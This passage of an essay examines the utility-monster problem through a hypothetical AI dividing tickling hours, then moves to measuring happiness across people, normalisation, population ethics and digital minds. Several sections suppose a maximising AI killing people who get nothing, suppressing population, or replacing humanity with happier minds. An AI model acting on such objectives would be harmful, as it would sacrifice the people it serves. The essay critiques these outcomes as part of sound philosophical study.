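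Ignoring all our intuitions about cases seems too hasty to me, because without them it would be hard to say why we should believe that happiness is good, let alone that we should maximise it. Showing that one particular intuition is unreliable is more promising, but then we need to explain why it is unreliable. With Nozick's monster, we might be bad at grasping enormous quantities of happiness. That explanation doesn't work for the tickling case, which involves ten people and a ratio of three to one.

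A better explanation is habit. We are used to diminishing returns, so we may keep feeling that Ana should share even after we are told that her returns are constant. To test this, we can spread out her hours so that she gets one a week for nearly two years and has no time to tire of it. It still seems unfair that she gets a turn every week and nobody else ever does. Habit might explain some of the discomfort, but probably not all.

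Parfit gives utilitarians another way to defend the conclusion. If we could imagine the monster's life, he says, the monster would seem "god-like", and we might become less sure that we had a right to equality with it, since we do not believe that the lower animals have a right to equality with us. He thought this reply had some force, but it has much less when the beneficiary is an ordinary woman who is very ticklish.

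### Whether we are monsters to animals

Nozick made a similar comparison immediately after introducing the monster, while examining a view he called "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people". On this view, people may sacrifice an animal if others gain more than it loses, but may not sacrifice a human being for others' benefit. If people are "utility devourers", who always gain far more from killing an animal than it loses, the view would almost always allow the killing. Nozick thought this might make animals too subordinate to people.

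A defender of the monster can use this to argue for accepting it. If we think our greater gains entitle us to eat animals, it is hard to see how we could object to a being that gained even more from eating us.

But the argument assumes that we gain more than the animals lose. Nozick pointed out that the relevant gain is only the extra pleasure of a meal with meat compared with a meal without it. He imagined someone who enjoys swinging a baseball bat but can swing it only where a cow's head is in the way. The person could touch their toes instead, but that would be less fun. Most people would not let them smash the cow's skull for the extra enjoyment. Nozick thought that the extra benefits Americans got from eating meat did not justify killing animals for it either. If the animals lose more than we gain, we are not utility monsters, and an AI that counted animals' happiness might stop us from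 eating them.

Even if we do gain more, the comparison doesn't show which belief to give up. Nozick said such examples can expose an inconsistency without showing how to resolve it. We might accept the monster or treat animals better. We might also think that people have a higher moral status than animals for some reason other than how much happiness they get from a resource, but that would not help Ana, since she and Ben are both human.

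### Monsters for other theories

Utilitarians can point out that rival theories have their own versions of the utility monster. Critics therefore need to be careful about what they put in place of the sum, although the tickling case is no fairer for it.

Barta (2021), in *A Bestiary of Utility Monsters*, sorts monsters by how their happiness rises as they get more resources:

| Type of monster | How its happiness rises | What other people get |
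|---|---|---|
| Universal | At a high constant rate | Nothing |
| Sub-optimal | At a low constant rate | Some at first, then nothing more |
| Para-optimal | More and more slowly, towards a limit | Nearly as much as they could use |
| Optimal | Up to a peak at some finite amount | As much as they could use, if there is enough |
| Supra-optimal | Faster and faster | As much as they could use, before the monster takes the rest |

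With constant returns, Ana is a universal monster. Barta's real-world example is someone with an implant that empties the stomach, so he can keep enjoying food without feeling full. If Ana's happiness levels off towards a ceiling, she is para-optimal. The square-root and logarithmic curves don't fit neatly into any of the five types, because they rise more and more slowly but never approach a limit.

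Barta rules out most of these monsters, arguing that they would need infinite resources or infinite happiness and that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. He acknowledges that a monster could avoid the resource problem by asking only for everything available. Ana's request, for 100 hours, is finite. He also discusses Daniel Hausman's claim that we cannot compare different people's utilities, which would remove the monster because there would be no total to maximise. Against Parfit, he argues that a theory has to deal with possible monsters as well as actual ones, and that people may one day build artificial minds of this kind.

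Maximising average happiness still gives Ana everything. As long as there are ten people, the average is just the total divided by ten, so she wins by 30 units to 12. Nozick noticed that this rule would also let someone murder everybody else if that made him ecstatic. If the AI painlessly killed the nine people who got no tickling, the average among those still alive would rise from 30 to 300. Parfit considers a version that averages over everyone who ever lives. Killing someone whose future would have been worth living then lowers the average, which removes the incentive to kill such people, but Ana still gets all the tickling.

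Maximin, which ranks outcomes by the well-being of the worst-off person, does not favour a happy utility monster, but it can give everything to someone who is very badly off and very hard to help. Suppose Ben is at −50, everyone else is at zero, and each hour gives Ben only a hundredth of a unit. Under maximin, the AI gives him all 100 hours and raises him to −49, although Ana would have gained 300 units from the same hours.

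Prioritarians face a similar difficulty, which Chappell credits to Theron Pummer. If a "Priority Monster" is sufficiently worse off than everyone else, giving it the slightest relief could justify great harms to the rest of us.

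## Whether one person's happiness can be measured against another's

Every total so far is based on the assumption that Ana's 3 units and Ben's 1 are units of the same thing. If they are not, adding them is like adding 3 rupees to 1 yen, and the sum is meaningless without an exchange rate.

### What choices can reveal

An AI could try to learn people's conversion rates by watching what they choose. Choices between guaranteed outcomes show only the order of a person's preferences, such as that Ben prefers 40 hours of tickling to 25, and 25 to none. Choices involving risk also show the relative size of the gaps between outcomes. Suppose the AI offers Ben either 25 hours for certain or a coin toss between 100 hours and none, and he doesn't mind which he gets. Then 25 hours is halfway between none and 100 on his scale. This fits the square-root curve, because √25 is 5, which is half of √100.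 With enough of these offers, the AI could trace the whole curve, which economists call a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function.

Suppose Ana, whose happiness is three times the square root of her hours, gets the same offer. She gets 15 units from 25 hours and 30 units from 100, so she is indifferent too. She will answer every question of this kind as Ben does, because multiplying all her numbers by 3, or even by a million, doesn't change how her options compare.

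So choices under risk show the shape of a person's utility curve but not its height. *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism* (Karni and Weymark, 2024) states the general result that multiplying such a utility function by any positive number, and adding any constant, doesn't change the choices it represents. The constant cancels out when the AI compares divisions, but the multiplier doesn't, and it is the only difference between Ana's curve and Ben's.

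Fixing a zero point would not tell us how much more one person enjoys something than another. *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?* (Christian List, 2002) tabulates which comparisons remain true under different kinds of rescaling. Suppose zero marks the line between pleasure and pain, and the only change allowed is to multiply each person's numbers by a positive constant, which can differ between people. It remains true that Ana and Ben both enjoy tickling, but not that Ana enjoys it three times as much, because dividing her numbers by 3 and leaving his alone would make the two equal.

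### A claim nobody could refute

The economist Lionel Robbins (1932) thought no other evidence could fill this gap. He was attacking the argument that, because of diminishing returns, moving money from rich people to poor people raises total satisfaction. Diminishing returns describe one person at different incomes, but the conclusion requires comparing two people.

Robbins wrote that if we disagree about whether A prefers one thing to another, we can ask him or watch what he does. But if we disagree about whether A gets more satisfaction from £1,000 than B gets from £2,000, asking them won't settle it, because each may claim to get more and neither can look into the other's mind. Testing their blood "would be a test of blood, not satisfaction". Robbins imagined a man who insists that members of his caste get ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as members of an inferior caste.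 We might call the claim hateful, but no one could show it to be true or false. Western democracies assume that people have an equal capacity for satisfaction when they set taxes, and Robbins regarded this assumption as a convention adopted for convenience or on ethical grounds.

This scepticism removes the AI's reason for giving Ana everything and Edgeworth's reason for giving the upper classes more, but it also removes the utilitarian argument for sharing with the other nine people. Diminishing returns favour an equal split only if we can compare what an hour does for one person with what it does for another. Without such comparisons, the AI can call one division better than another only when somebody gains and nobody loses. By this test, no division is better than giving Ana all 100 hours, because she would lose from any change. The same test finds nothing better than an equal split, or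 than giving everything to Ben, because any change would again make somebody worse off. The AI still has to choose, and Barta points out that people in this position often have to act as though comparisons were possible.

### Whether anyone can state the monster

Hausman (1995), in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, argues that Nozick's utility monster is incoherent if utility only represents preferences. He is criticising the preference theory of well-being.

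Suppose first that utility numbers only rank outcomes from worst to best for each person. We could then label three outcomes for Ben as 1, 2 and 3, or as 1, 2 and 1,000. The gaps between the numbers are arbitrary even for Ben alone, so it makes no sense to say that a utility monster always gains more than Ben loses.

Choices under risk let us compare the sizes of gaps on one person's scale. Hausman argues that they don't let us compare different people if the scales have no top or bottom, because everyone is then infinitely far from both ends. If the scales have both, he thinks the only correct method is the zero-one rule, which gives 0 to the bottom of a person's ranking of everything he has conceived of and 1 to the top. His reason is that two people at the bottom of their rankings both have no preferences satisfied, so neither can have less satisfaction than the other. Other defenders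 of the rule usually argue that it is fair.

If each person's happiness is scored from 0 for his worst outcome to 1 for his best, nobody can gain more than 1. A victim who falls from his best outcome to his worst loses 1, so a utility monster cannot gain more from that sacrifice than the victim loses.

The zero-one rule can still let the AI give Ana every hour of tickling. Suppose the 100 hours would raise her score from 0.50 to 0.53 but Ben's only from 0.50 to 0.51, because tickling matters more to her, compared with everything else she can imagine, than it does to him. If each hour adds the same amount, the total is highest when Ana gets all 100. The rule limits how much anyone can gain, but Ana gets every hour with a gain of only 0.03.

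In a critical note on the article, Weintraub (1996) replied that the arguments for the rule fail. Hausman himself doesn't recommend the rule as a guide to how well off people are. Under it, someone who can imagine great bliss counts as worse off than his neighbours, because his actual life is further below the best he can conceive. Hausman takes results like this as a reason to reject the preference theory of well-being. The AI in the tickling case doesn't rely on that theory. A hedonist can say that Ana's pleasure is stronger than Ben's, whatever either of them would choose.

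### Whether pleasure has a real strength

List's distinction between underdetermined and indeterminate claims helps the hedonist here. The evidence underdetermines a claim if it fits both that claim and some rival. The claim is indeterminate if there is also no fact about which of the rivals is true. List accepts that the evidence underdetermines comparisons of different people's happiness, but it doesn't follow that the comparisons are indeterminate.

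A change within one person's life suggests that there is a fact about whether one person enjoys something more than another does. Suppose an illness dulls Ana's enjoyment of tickling to a third of what it was. She would still prefer more hours to fewer, and would make the same choices between a guaranteed number of hours and a coin toss for more, but she would probably notice the difference. If so, pleasure has a strength that these choices do not reveal, and somebody who had always felt as Ana does now would be much like Ben. Ana is comparing a present feeling with a memory, which may mislead her, but rejecting her comparison for that reason would also cast doubt on anyone's claim to have enjoyed Tuesday more than Monday.

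The AI would still need a way to measure this strength. List suggests positing a fixed connection between utility and something observable. For example, the AI might assume that a certain pattern of brain activity means the same amount of pleasure in everyone. It could not prove this, but List thinks the choice need not be arbitrary. He compares it to translation. Following the philosopher W. V. Quine, he holds that rival schemes of meaning can fit all the evidence and that long-standing conventions settle which one people use.

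The assumption is easiest to accept for minds that are very alike. Barta imagines artificial minds whose contents anyone can inspect. If two of them were identical copies in the same state, and felt anything at all, it would be odd to suppose that one felt three times as much as the other. The assumption is harder to accept for Ana and Ben, who are less alike.

Another method is to imagine being Ana for an hour, then Ben, and ask which you would prefer. Hausman objects that if you would rather be Ana because you think she is better off, your preference depends on the comparison and can't be evidence for it.

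Economists disagree about how much of this to accept. Ng (1997) argues that economists went too far in replacing happiness with choice, which left them unable to tackle many important problems. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, denies that well-being has a precise quantitative content of its own. If she is right, there may be no exact ratio between Ana's happiness and Ben's for a better instrument to find.

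A vague comparison is enough for many purposes. We can be confident that a kidney stone hurts more than a stubbed toe without knowing how many times more. But with constant returns, the AI would give Ana everything even if her rate were 1.01 and everyone else's were 1. It is hard to believe that any comparison between two people's feelings is that precise.

### Choosing a unit

A planner who can't measure feelings might still measure each person's gains against something outside the two people that both of them value. Caradonna and Raines (2026) develop a general theory of such units in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*. In their simplest example, everyone values an extra unit of some good equally, however much they already have, so the planner can express all other gains in units of that good.

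Suppose the good is chocolate, and Ana would give up three bars for an hour of tickling while Ben would give up one. Measured in bars, an hour is worth 3 to Ana and 1 to Ben, so the AI gives her all 100 hours. But the unit could equally be an hour of tickling. An hour is then worth 1 to each of them by definition, and every way of dividing the hours scores the same. If the AI also had chocolate to hand out, it would now give it to Ben, because a bar is worth an hour to him and only 20 minutes to Ana.

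The choice of unit has decided who wins, even though nobody's preferences have changed. Caradonna and Raines acknowledge that different admissible units will generally lead to different rankings, and that choosing one requires some further economic or moral consideration. They also don't claim that their units measure what people literally feel.

### Giving everyone the same scale

Another way to choose is normalisation, which rescales people's utilities so that some feature of them, such as the distance from worst to best, is the same for everyone. One such rule sets each person's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1, then adds up the rescaled utilities. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, showed that this is the only rule that satisfies a set of weakened versions of the economist Kenneth Arrow's conditions for combining preferences.

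In the tickling case, each person's worst available outcome is no hours, which scores 0, and their best is all 100, which scores 1. With constant returns, every hour is worth 0.01 to whoever gets it, so every division of the hours gives a total of 1. With square-root returns, h hours are worth √h/10 to anyone, so the equal split gives the highest total.

| Division of the 100 hours | Plain sum, constant returns | Normalised, constant returns | Plain sum, square-root returns | Normalised, square-root returns |
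|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to Ana | 300 | 1 | 30 | 1 |
| All to Ben | 100 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 50 to Ana, about 5.6 to each other person | 200 | 1 | 42.4 | 2.83 |
| 10 to each person | 120 | 1 | 37.9 | 3.16 |

With constant returns, then, every division gives the same total, so the AI may give Ana everything but no longer has to. Sidgwick's principle of equality, which he kept for ties, would favour equal shares. But when returns increase, normalisation can't stop one person from getting everything. If happiness is the square of the hours, giving all 100 to one person scores 1, while an equal split scores only 0.1.

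Karni and Weymark defend the 0-to-1 scale as a moral judgement. They measure how strongly a person prefers one option to another by how large an increase in his chance of getting his best outcome instead of his worst would be worth as much to him. They count two options as equally good if two people have opposite preferences of equal strength between them and everyone else is indifferent. They acknowledge that this treats people as having the same capacity for well-being "even if they do not". The tickling case stipulates that people's capacities differ, so normalising their happiness replaces the sum with a different rule and does not correct the measurement.

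### What the common scale costs

Suppose the AI can either tell Ben a joke, which would raise his happiness by 1 unit, or give a painkiller to Eve, who is in agony, which would raise hers by 500. If those are the only two options, and each person's happiness is rescaled so that their worse option counts as 0 and their better option as 1, the joke and the painkiller tie. If a second person would also enjoy the joke, the joke beats the painkiller by 2 to 1.

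The scores also depend on options that nobody would choose. *Quantifying Inefficiency (2024)* credits Arrow with noticing that adding or removing an inferior alternative can change the result. With constant returns, suppose the AI gains the ability to give Ana an electric shock worth −300 units while giving nobody any tickling. Her scale now runs from −300 to 300, so an hour of tickling raises her score by only 0.005, while it still raises everyone else's by 0.01. The AI therefore stops tickling Ana altogether.

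*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, by Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, is mainly about how to compare moral theories when we are unsure which is right, but they note that comparing people poses a problem of the same form. They call a method narrow if it rescales everything for each decision. They show that any narrow method can recommend A over B, B over C and then C over A. They prefer a broad method, which uses one scale for all the decisions that might come up.

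A broad scale would help Eve, because escaping agony would move her much further along her lifetime range than a joke would move Ben along his. But it can bring back the tickling result, because 100 hours may cover a larger share of Ana's range than of anyone else's. The narrow scale protects the other nine only because it leaves out how much each person has at stake.

Even a broad scale gives the same total range to someone who feels everything faintly and someone who feels everything intensely. In the comments on a forum summary of Hausman's article, one contributor objects that a bacterium's move from its worst state to its best would count as much as a human's. Another replies that the objection applies only if bacteria have morally relevant preferences, and suggests that utilitarianism may be at fault.

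Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord tentatively favour variance normalisation, which gives everyone the same spread of scores around their average. They object that the 0-to-1 scale depends only on each person's highest and lowest scores. Suppose there are ten outcomes. Cara scores five at 0 and five at 1, while Dev scores one at 0, one at 1 and eight at 0.5. Their standard deviations, a usual measure of spread, are 0.5 and about 0.22. Making these equal gives Dev's full range more than twice the weight of Cara's, which stops her from dominating decisions because she puts everything at one extreme or the other. In the tickling case everyone's curve has the same shape, so this method gives the same results as the 0-to-1 scale if it treats everyone's possible shares alike.

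### When the estimates are wrong

Suppose that happiness is comparable between people, that returns are constant, and that Ana is no more ticklish than anyone else. All ten people get 1 unit from an hour, but the AI has to estimate their rates. Its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2, so about two thirds of its estimates lie between 0.8 and 1.2.

The AI gives all 100 hours to the person with the highest estimate. In a group of ten, that estimate will average about 1.31, so the AI predicts about 131 units but produces 100. Choosing the highest estimate tends to select the largest overestimate, and the error grows with the size of the group. With 1,000 people, the AI would predict about 165 units and still produce 100.

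The mistake doesn't reduce total happiness, because an hour produces 1 unit whoever gets it. But nine people get nothing because of random error, and an AI that maximises only the total has no reason to correct that.

A more careful AI would adjust its estimates towards the group average. If true rates vary with the same standard deviation as the errors, the best guess for each person is halfway between their estimate and the average. This lowers the AI's forecast from about 144 units to about 122, which is what it will get on average. But the adjustment keeps everyone in the same order, so the same person still gets every hour.

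Diminishing returns do more to limit the damage. If all ten people are identical, each person's happiness grows with the square root of their hours, and the machine makes the same errors as before, it gives the most overrated person about 17 hours and the most underrated about 5. Total happiness is then only about 2% lower than under an equal split.

### When people exaggerate

If the AI asks people how much they enjoy tickling, the errors will no longer be random. With constant returns, Ben can get all 100 hours by claiming a rate of 4. Ana can win them back by claiming 5, and neither has a reason to stop there. If the AI measures laughter instead, people will learn to exaggerate it.

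*Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities (2019)* notes that normalisation stops people from gaining by scaling all their reported utilities up or down. If Ben multiplies all his numbers by 4, the AI cancels the increase when it normalises them.

Ben can still lie about the shape of his curve. Suppose everyone's happiness rises with the square root of their hours and the AI uses the 0-to-1 scale, so that Ben gets 10 hours if he is honest. He claims instead that anything less than 55 hours is worthless to him and that 55 would satisfy him completely. If the AI gives him nothing and divides the time equally among the other nine, the total score is 3. If it gives him 55 hours and the others 5 each, the score is 1 for Ben plus about 2.01 for the rest, or 3.01 in total, so the AI gives him the 55 hours.

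A better normalisation would not solve the problem completely. According to *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, people can gain by lying about their preferences under every method of this kind, unless one person's preferences always decide the outcome. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) list the same difficulty among their objections to building AI systems that maximise people's combined preferences. They also object that the preferences people report may not reflect their welfare.

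## When the AI can also decide how many minds exist

In the tickling case, the ten people already exist, and the AI only decides who gets the hours. An AI that can create people can also raise the total by making more of them.

Suppose the AI can bring about one of two worlds. In the small world, 10 billion people each have a lifetime happiness of 100 units. In the crowded world, 10 trillion people each have 0.2 units, so their pleasures barely outweigh their pains. The small world contains 1 trillion units and the crowded world 2 trillion, so a total utilitarian has to prefer the crowded world. However happy the small world is, enough lives that are barely worth living will add up to more. Parfit named this the repugnant conclusion.

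The tickling case gives all the happiness to one person, while the repugnant conclusion spreads it so thinly that nobody has much. Both follow because the sum doesn't depend on how happiness is distributed. If Ana has 300 units, the total is the same as if 1,500 people have 0.2 units each.

### What a life costs

Diminishing returns left some hours for the other nine people, because Ana's later hours added less happiness than their first ones. When the AI can create people, diminishing returns favour the crowded world instead. Suppose Ana is left out and the AI can make as many people like Ben as it wants, each with square-root returns, without using up any resources. If N people share the 100 hours equally, total happiness is 10√N, so every extra person raises it. Ten people get ten hours each and produce about 32 units, while a hundred thousand people get 3.6 seconds each and produce about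 3,162.

Real people use up resources before they enjoy anything. Suppose each life uses k hours this way, and a person given s hours has happiness √(s − k). The 100-hour budget supports 100/s people, so total happiness is 100√(s − k)/s, which is highest when s = 2k. If k is one hour, the AI creates 50 people with 1 unit of happiness each, although ten people would have had 3 units each. If k is 36 seconds, it creates 5,000 people with 0.1 units each. The smaller k is, the closer the AI comes to the repugnant conclusion.

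The AI must also know where zero lies, the point at which a life is neither worth living nor worth avoiding. When it was only dividing hours among ten people, misjudging how happy Ben was overall did no harm. But if the AI now puts everyone's happiness 0.15 units too high, correcting the mistake takes 1.5 billion units from the small world and 1.5 trillion from the crowded one, which leaves the small world with the larger total. An even larger population would restore the repugnant conclusion as long as the lives in it stayed above zero, but nobody can measure a whole life to within 0.15% of a very good one.

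### Averaging

An AI that maximised average happiness would choose the small world, where the average is 100 instead of 0.2. It would also choose a single person at 101 over 10 billion people at 100. If it averaged over everyone who ever lives, it would no longer have a reason to kill the nine people who got no tickling. But it would still prevent the birth of a child who would have 99 units in a world where everybody else has 100, although the child would have a wonderful life and nobody would be worse off. Growiec and Prettner (2026) warn in *The Economics of p(doom)*, a paper on the risks and benefits of advanced AI, that a powerful AI maximising average happiness would aim to keep the population low, by anything from birth control to killing.

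Averaging can also favour misery. Adding 10 billion people at 90 units to the small world lowers the average to 95, while adding 10 million people in torment, at −1,000 each, lowers it only to about 98.9. The AI would therefore rather create the people in torment. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, mentions this as a dramatic failure of averaging.

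Combining the two rules doesn't help much. If the AI adds the total to 10 billion times the average, the small world gets 1 trillion from each part, for a score of 2 trillion. The crowded world gets 2 trillion from its total and 2 billion from its average, so it still wins narrowly. As Eckersley points out, under a weighting that seems sensible for the present population, the average could stop affecting the decision once technology allows a much larger population.

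### Minds that are cheap to please

Human beings take a lot of resources to create and sustain, which limits how far an AI could go towards the crowded world. Digital minds, which run as software, might not need as many. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, define a super-beneficiary as a being that is superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources. They prefer the term to "utility monster", which they consider pejorative. They distinguish this from the more controversial idea of a being whose interests count for more because it has a higher moral status than we do.

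Anyone with the hardware can copy software quickly and exactly, so a population of digital minds could grow as much in a fraction of a human lifetime as the human population does in centuries. This undermines the protection that diminishing returns gave Ben. Each copy of Ana tires of tickling as fast as she does, but the AI can switch to a fresh one. With square-root returns, Ana got 50 hours and each of the other nine people got about 5.6. If the AI adds 99 free copies of Ana, each of the hundred Anas gets just under an hour and Ben gets less than 7 minutes. Even if the AI divided the time equally among all 109, Ben would get only 55 minutes.

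Copying also makes minds easy to replace. Shulman and Bostrom expect economic pressure to delete older minds and run newer ones on the same hardware, and suggest that a digital mind that would otherwise die early might have a strong claim to a longer life. Deleting a mind doesn't change the plain sum if an equally happy mind takes its place.

Running costs could matter even more. Digital minds don't need housing or medicine, and computer hardware has become far cheaper. Shulman and Bostrom suppose that the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year. Ten minds running for twelve months get 120 months of life, so the ratio is 120 to 1. If each month is equally pleasant and returns are constant, the AI would give digital minds all the energy, for the same reason it gave Ana all the hours. The figures are an illustration, not a forecast, but the AI would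 make the same choice at 2 to 1.

A digital mind might also think thousands of times faster than a person, fitting thousands of years of experience into one calendar year. Running twice as fast takes roughly twice as much hardware, so speed doesn't produce much more happiness per unit of energy. But it lets one mind use vast resources without getting bored or running out of time. A fast mind is therefore the closest digital equivalent of Ana, a single individual whose gain in happiness from each extra unit of resources barely falls until the hardware nears its technical limits. Speed also makes Nozick's utility monster easier to imagine, because the monster could have an ordinary good life that lasts a million times as long. Because the gain goes to a mind that already exists, it counts even for people who think we have no reason to create happy beings.

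Digital minds might also feel more pleasure than humans do. Human pleasure evolved to promote reproduction, and boredom and tolerance stop us from enjoying the same thing for ever. Evolution may also have made our worst pains stronger than our best pleasures, because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal matters as much. An engineer could design digital minds without these limits. If a month of digital life contained ten times as much pleasure as a month of human life, the ratio would rise from 120:1 to 1,200:1.

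The engineer's job is even easier if well-being consists of getting what you want, as desire theories hold. A mind could want only that there be at least fourteen stars, or that someone press a certain red button once. Some desire theorists exclude unreasonable wishes, such as an obsession with counting the blades of grass on Princeton's lawns. Shulman and Bostrom reply that a digital mind could want love and knowledge, as we do, and get them in virtual reality using few resources.

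Minds with superhumanly strong desires are harder to design, because they bring back the problem of comparing one mind's desires with another's. Normalising every mind to the 0-to-1 scale would largely rule them out, but it wouldn't limit the number of minds. A million copies could still score a million in total.

### Which steps need consciousness

A hedonist cares about copying, running costs and speed only if digital minds feel something. A system without experiences has no pleasure, so copying it or running it faster adds nothing to the total. Superhumanly intense pleasure also requires consciousness. Easily satisfied desires may not, because Shulman and Bostrom treat a preference as something we attribute to a system to explain its behaviour, and software can have preferences in that sense without feeling anything. A hedonist can reply that this is a good reason to reject desire theories.

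Experts disagree about whether software can be conscious. The neuroscientist Seth (2026), in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, thinks consciousness is more likely to be a property of life than of computation. In Nautilus' *Could AI Have Consciousness That Isn’t Human-Like?* (2026), the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith says consciousness requires a nervous system with large-scale rhythmic activity. Schneider, in *Don’t mistake chatbot intelligence for consciousness*, finds no compelling evidence that today's chatbots are conscious, and warns that even a superintelligence might experience nothing. Down To Earth's *Why AI consciousness could become the next great societal divide* reports that David Chalmers thinks conscious AI is possible in principle and sees a small chance that it already exists. The article also describes a survey of 1,202 Americans in which 45% thought future AI could never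 be conscious and 23% thought it could.

An AI that maximises expected happiness multiplies each possible amount of happiness by its probability, so doubt about whether digital minds are conscious would not by itself stop it from giving them all the energy. At 120 to 1, it would do so as long as it put the chance that they are conscious above 1 in 120, or about 0.8%. Someone who is 95% sure that software can't feel anything would still have to accept a ratio of 6 to 1 in its favour. The people who called conscious AI impossible escape this only if they mean it literally. Whether humans get any energy could therefore depend on whether the probability is 0.5% or 1%, and it is hard to see how anyone could tell the two apart.

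A pleasure counts in the hedonist's sum even if the life it belongs to contains little else. If one delightful minute of simulated experience produced the most pleasure for the computing power used, the AI would fill its hardware with repetitions of that minute. Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue in *The Rights Monster* that even if current AI systems were conscious, they would have the wrong kind of consciousness for personhood, partly because they operate in swarms. This may be a good argument against giving them legal rights, but an AI can add up pleasure without counting persons.

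The philosophers William MacAskill and Lucius Caviola write that within a few years of the first AI systems that matter morally for their own sake, there could be so many that their collective interests would outweigh those of all human beings. The claim appears in *¿Podría la IA tener conciencia?*, elDiarioAR's Spanish version of their 2026 essay for the Guardian. They think that sophisticated long-term preferences, and not only consciousness, might make an AI matter morally.

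Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, quoted the claim in Mint and called it unacceptable. He attributed it to MacAskill alone. His quotation has an ellipsis where the translation has "could exist", which makes a possibility sound like a prediction. He wants companies to build AI that has no moral claims on us. That would avoid the conflict, but a total utilitarian would count every happy mind that nobody created as a loss. *Why digital minds could be a big deal* gives a more modest estimate, that the number of AI systems that matter morally is plausibly comparable to the number of people. In that case, the number of AI systems alone would not outweigh humanity's interests, though their low running costs still might.

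In *Suicidal Compassion*, the AI safety researcher Hendrycks (2026) charges that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a cosmos full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to achieve it. Whatever those people would do, human extinction is an improvement on the total view if enough happier minds take our place. Shulman and Bostrom don't recommend replacing humanity. They think ignoring the interests of such minds could be a moral catastrophe, but naively respecting those interests could be disastrous for humanity, so they look for a way for humans and these minds to share resources.

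### Why no ranking of populations satisfies everyone

It would be natural to look for a better rule than the total or the average. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved that every rule of this kind has some consequence that most people find unacceptable. Eckersley sets out his simplest version, which has four conditions:

- **Quality:** there is some equal population of very happy people that is at least as good as any population, of any size, whose lives are barely worth living.
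- **Inequality aversion:** if a happy group lives alongside a large enough group of much less happy people, it would be at least as good for all of them to have the same level of happiness, even one only slightly above that of the less happy group.
- **Egalitarian dominance:** if two populations are the same size, one is perfectly equal, and everyone in it is happier than everyone in the other, then it is better.
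- **Dominance addition:** making everyone happier while also adding people whose lives are worth living doesn't make things worse.

Each sounds reasonable, but they can't all be true. Suppose 10 billion people have 100 units each, and that this population is as good as the quality condition requires. Raising them all to 101 and adding a vast number of people at 0.1 is no worse, by dominance addition. If the added group is large enough, giving everybody 0.2 instead is at least as good, by inequality aversion. Giving the same number of people 0.3 is better still, by egalitarian dominance. So a huge population at 0.3 is better than the 10 billion at 100, which contradicts the quality condition.

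Total utilitarians give up the quality condition. Averaging conflicts with dominance addition, because adding the people at 0.1 lowers the average from 100 to almost 0.1, even though the original people become happier.

Another of Arrhenius's theorems shows that any complete ranking of populations must lead to at least one of these six conclusions, which Eckersley states informally:

| Conclusion | What it asks us to accept |
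|---|---|
| Repugnant | For any very happy population, some much larger one with lives barely worth living is better |
| Sadistic | Adding a few people in torment can be better than adding many people with lives worth living |
| Very anti-egalitarian | For any equal population, some less equal one of the same size is better, despite having less happiness |
| Anti-dominance | One population can be better than another of the same size although everyone in it is less happy |
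| Anti-addition | Adding a group can make things worse when adding a larger and less happy group would make them better |
| Extreme priority | No number of wonderful new lives makes up for one person's life slipping from just above zero to just below it |

### Whether the AI should be uncertain

Eckersley concludes that an AI making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should have an uncertain objective rather than a fixed one that ranks every outcome. The objective could leave some pairs of outcomes unranked, or assign probabilities to which outcome in a pair is better. He argues that learning the objective from people wouldn't avoid the problem, because their choices between pairs of outcomes would contain the same conflicts.

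He also proves that doubting a single comparison is not enough. In the argument about the four conditions, an AI might be unsure only whether 10 billion people at 100 are better than the huge population at 0.3. But the other three steps together imply that the huge population is better, so the AI must also doubt at least one of them.

The theorem shows that at least one of the conditions is false, but one of the complete rankings could still be correct. A total utilitarian who accepts the repugnant conclusion, for example, has a consistent objective. To conclude that an AI should be uncertain, Eckersley also needs the premise that we don't know which condition to reject. He argues that it would be irresponsible to build one of the six conclusions into an AI while there is so much uncertainty and so little political agreement. That seems right, but it depends on the current state of ethics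 and politics, and a convincing defence of the repugnant conclusion would weaken it.

An AI that is uncertain which outcome is better also needs a way to decide what to do. Eckersley calls this the largest difficulty with leaving outcomes unranked. He suggests that the AI might ask for human supervision, look for a clearly better option, do nothing or choose at random, and admits that none of these is ideal. Choosing at random could produce the crowded world. Doing nothing is safer when the present situation is tolerable, but if an AI that allocates medical care does nothing, some patients will die.

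Suppose the AI gives the total view a 30% chance of being right and the average view 70%, puts their scores on a common scale and maximises the expected score. It then has a complete ranking again, so Arrhenius's theorem still applies. Uncertainty helps only if it changes how the AI acts, for example by making it ask before it does anything irreversible.

The theorem doesn't directly help Ben either, because its four conditions conflict only when we compare populations of different sizes, and the tickling case has ten people throughout. Eckersley suspects that similar conflicts arise between almost any competing aims, including fairness and well-being. If so, an AI that was also uncertain about fairness might hesitate before giving Ana everything.

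### Setting the weight on numbers

Growiec and Prettner, whose paper first appeared in 2025, compare three objectives that an advanced AI might have. They call maximising the total Benthamite, maximising the average Millian, and looking only at the worst-off person Rawlsian, after the philosopher John Rawls. They fit all three into one formula, which at any moment gives the score

N^ν × u((c₁^μ + c₂^μ + … + c_N^μ)^(1/μ)).

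Here N is the number of people, each c is one person's consumption, and u converts consumption into well-being. The number μ sets how much inequality matters. When μ = 1, inequality doesn't matter, and as μ falls without limit, only the person who consumes least counts. The number ν, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to population size. The Benthamite objective has μ = 1 and ν = 1, the Millian has μ = 1 and ν = 0, and the Rawlsian has ν = 0 with μ falling without limit.

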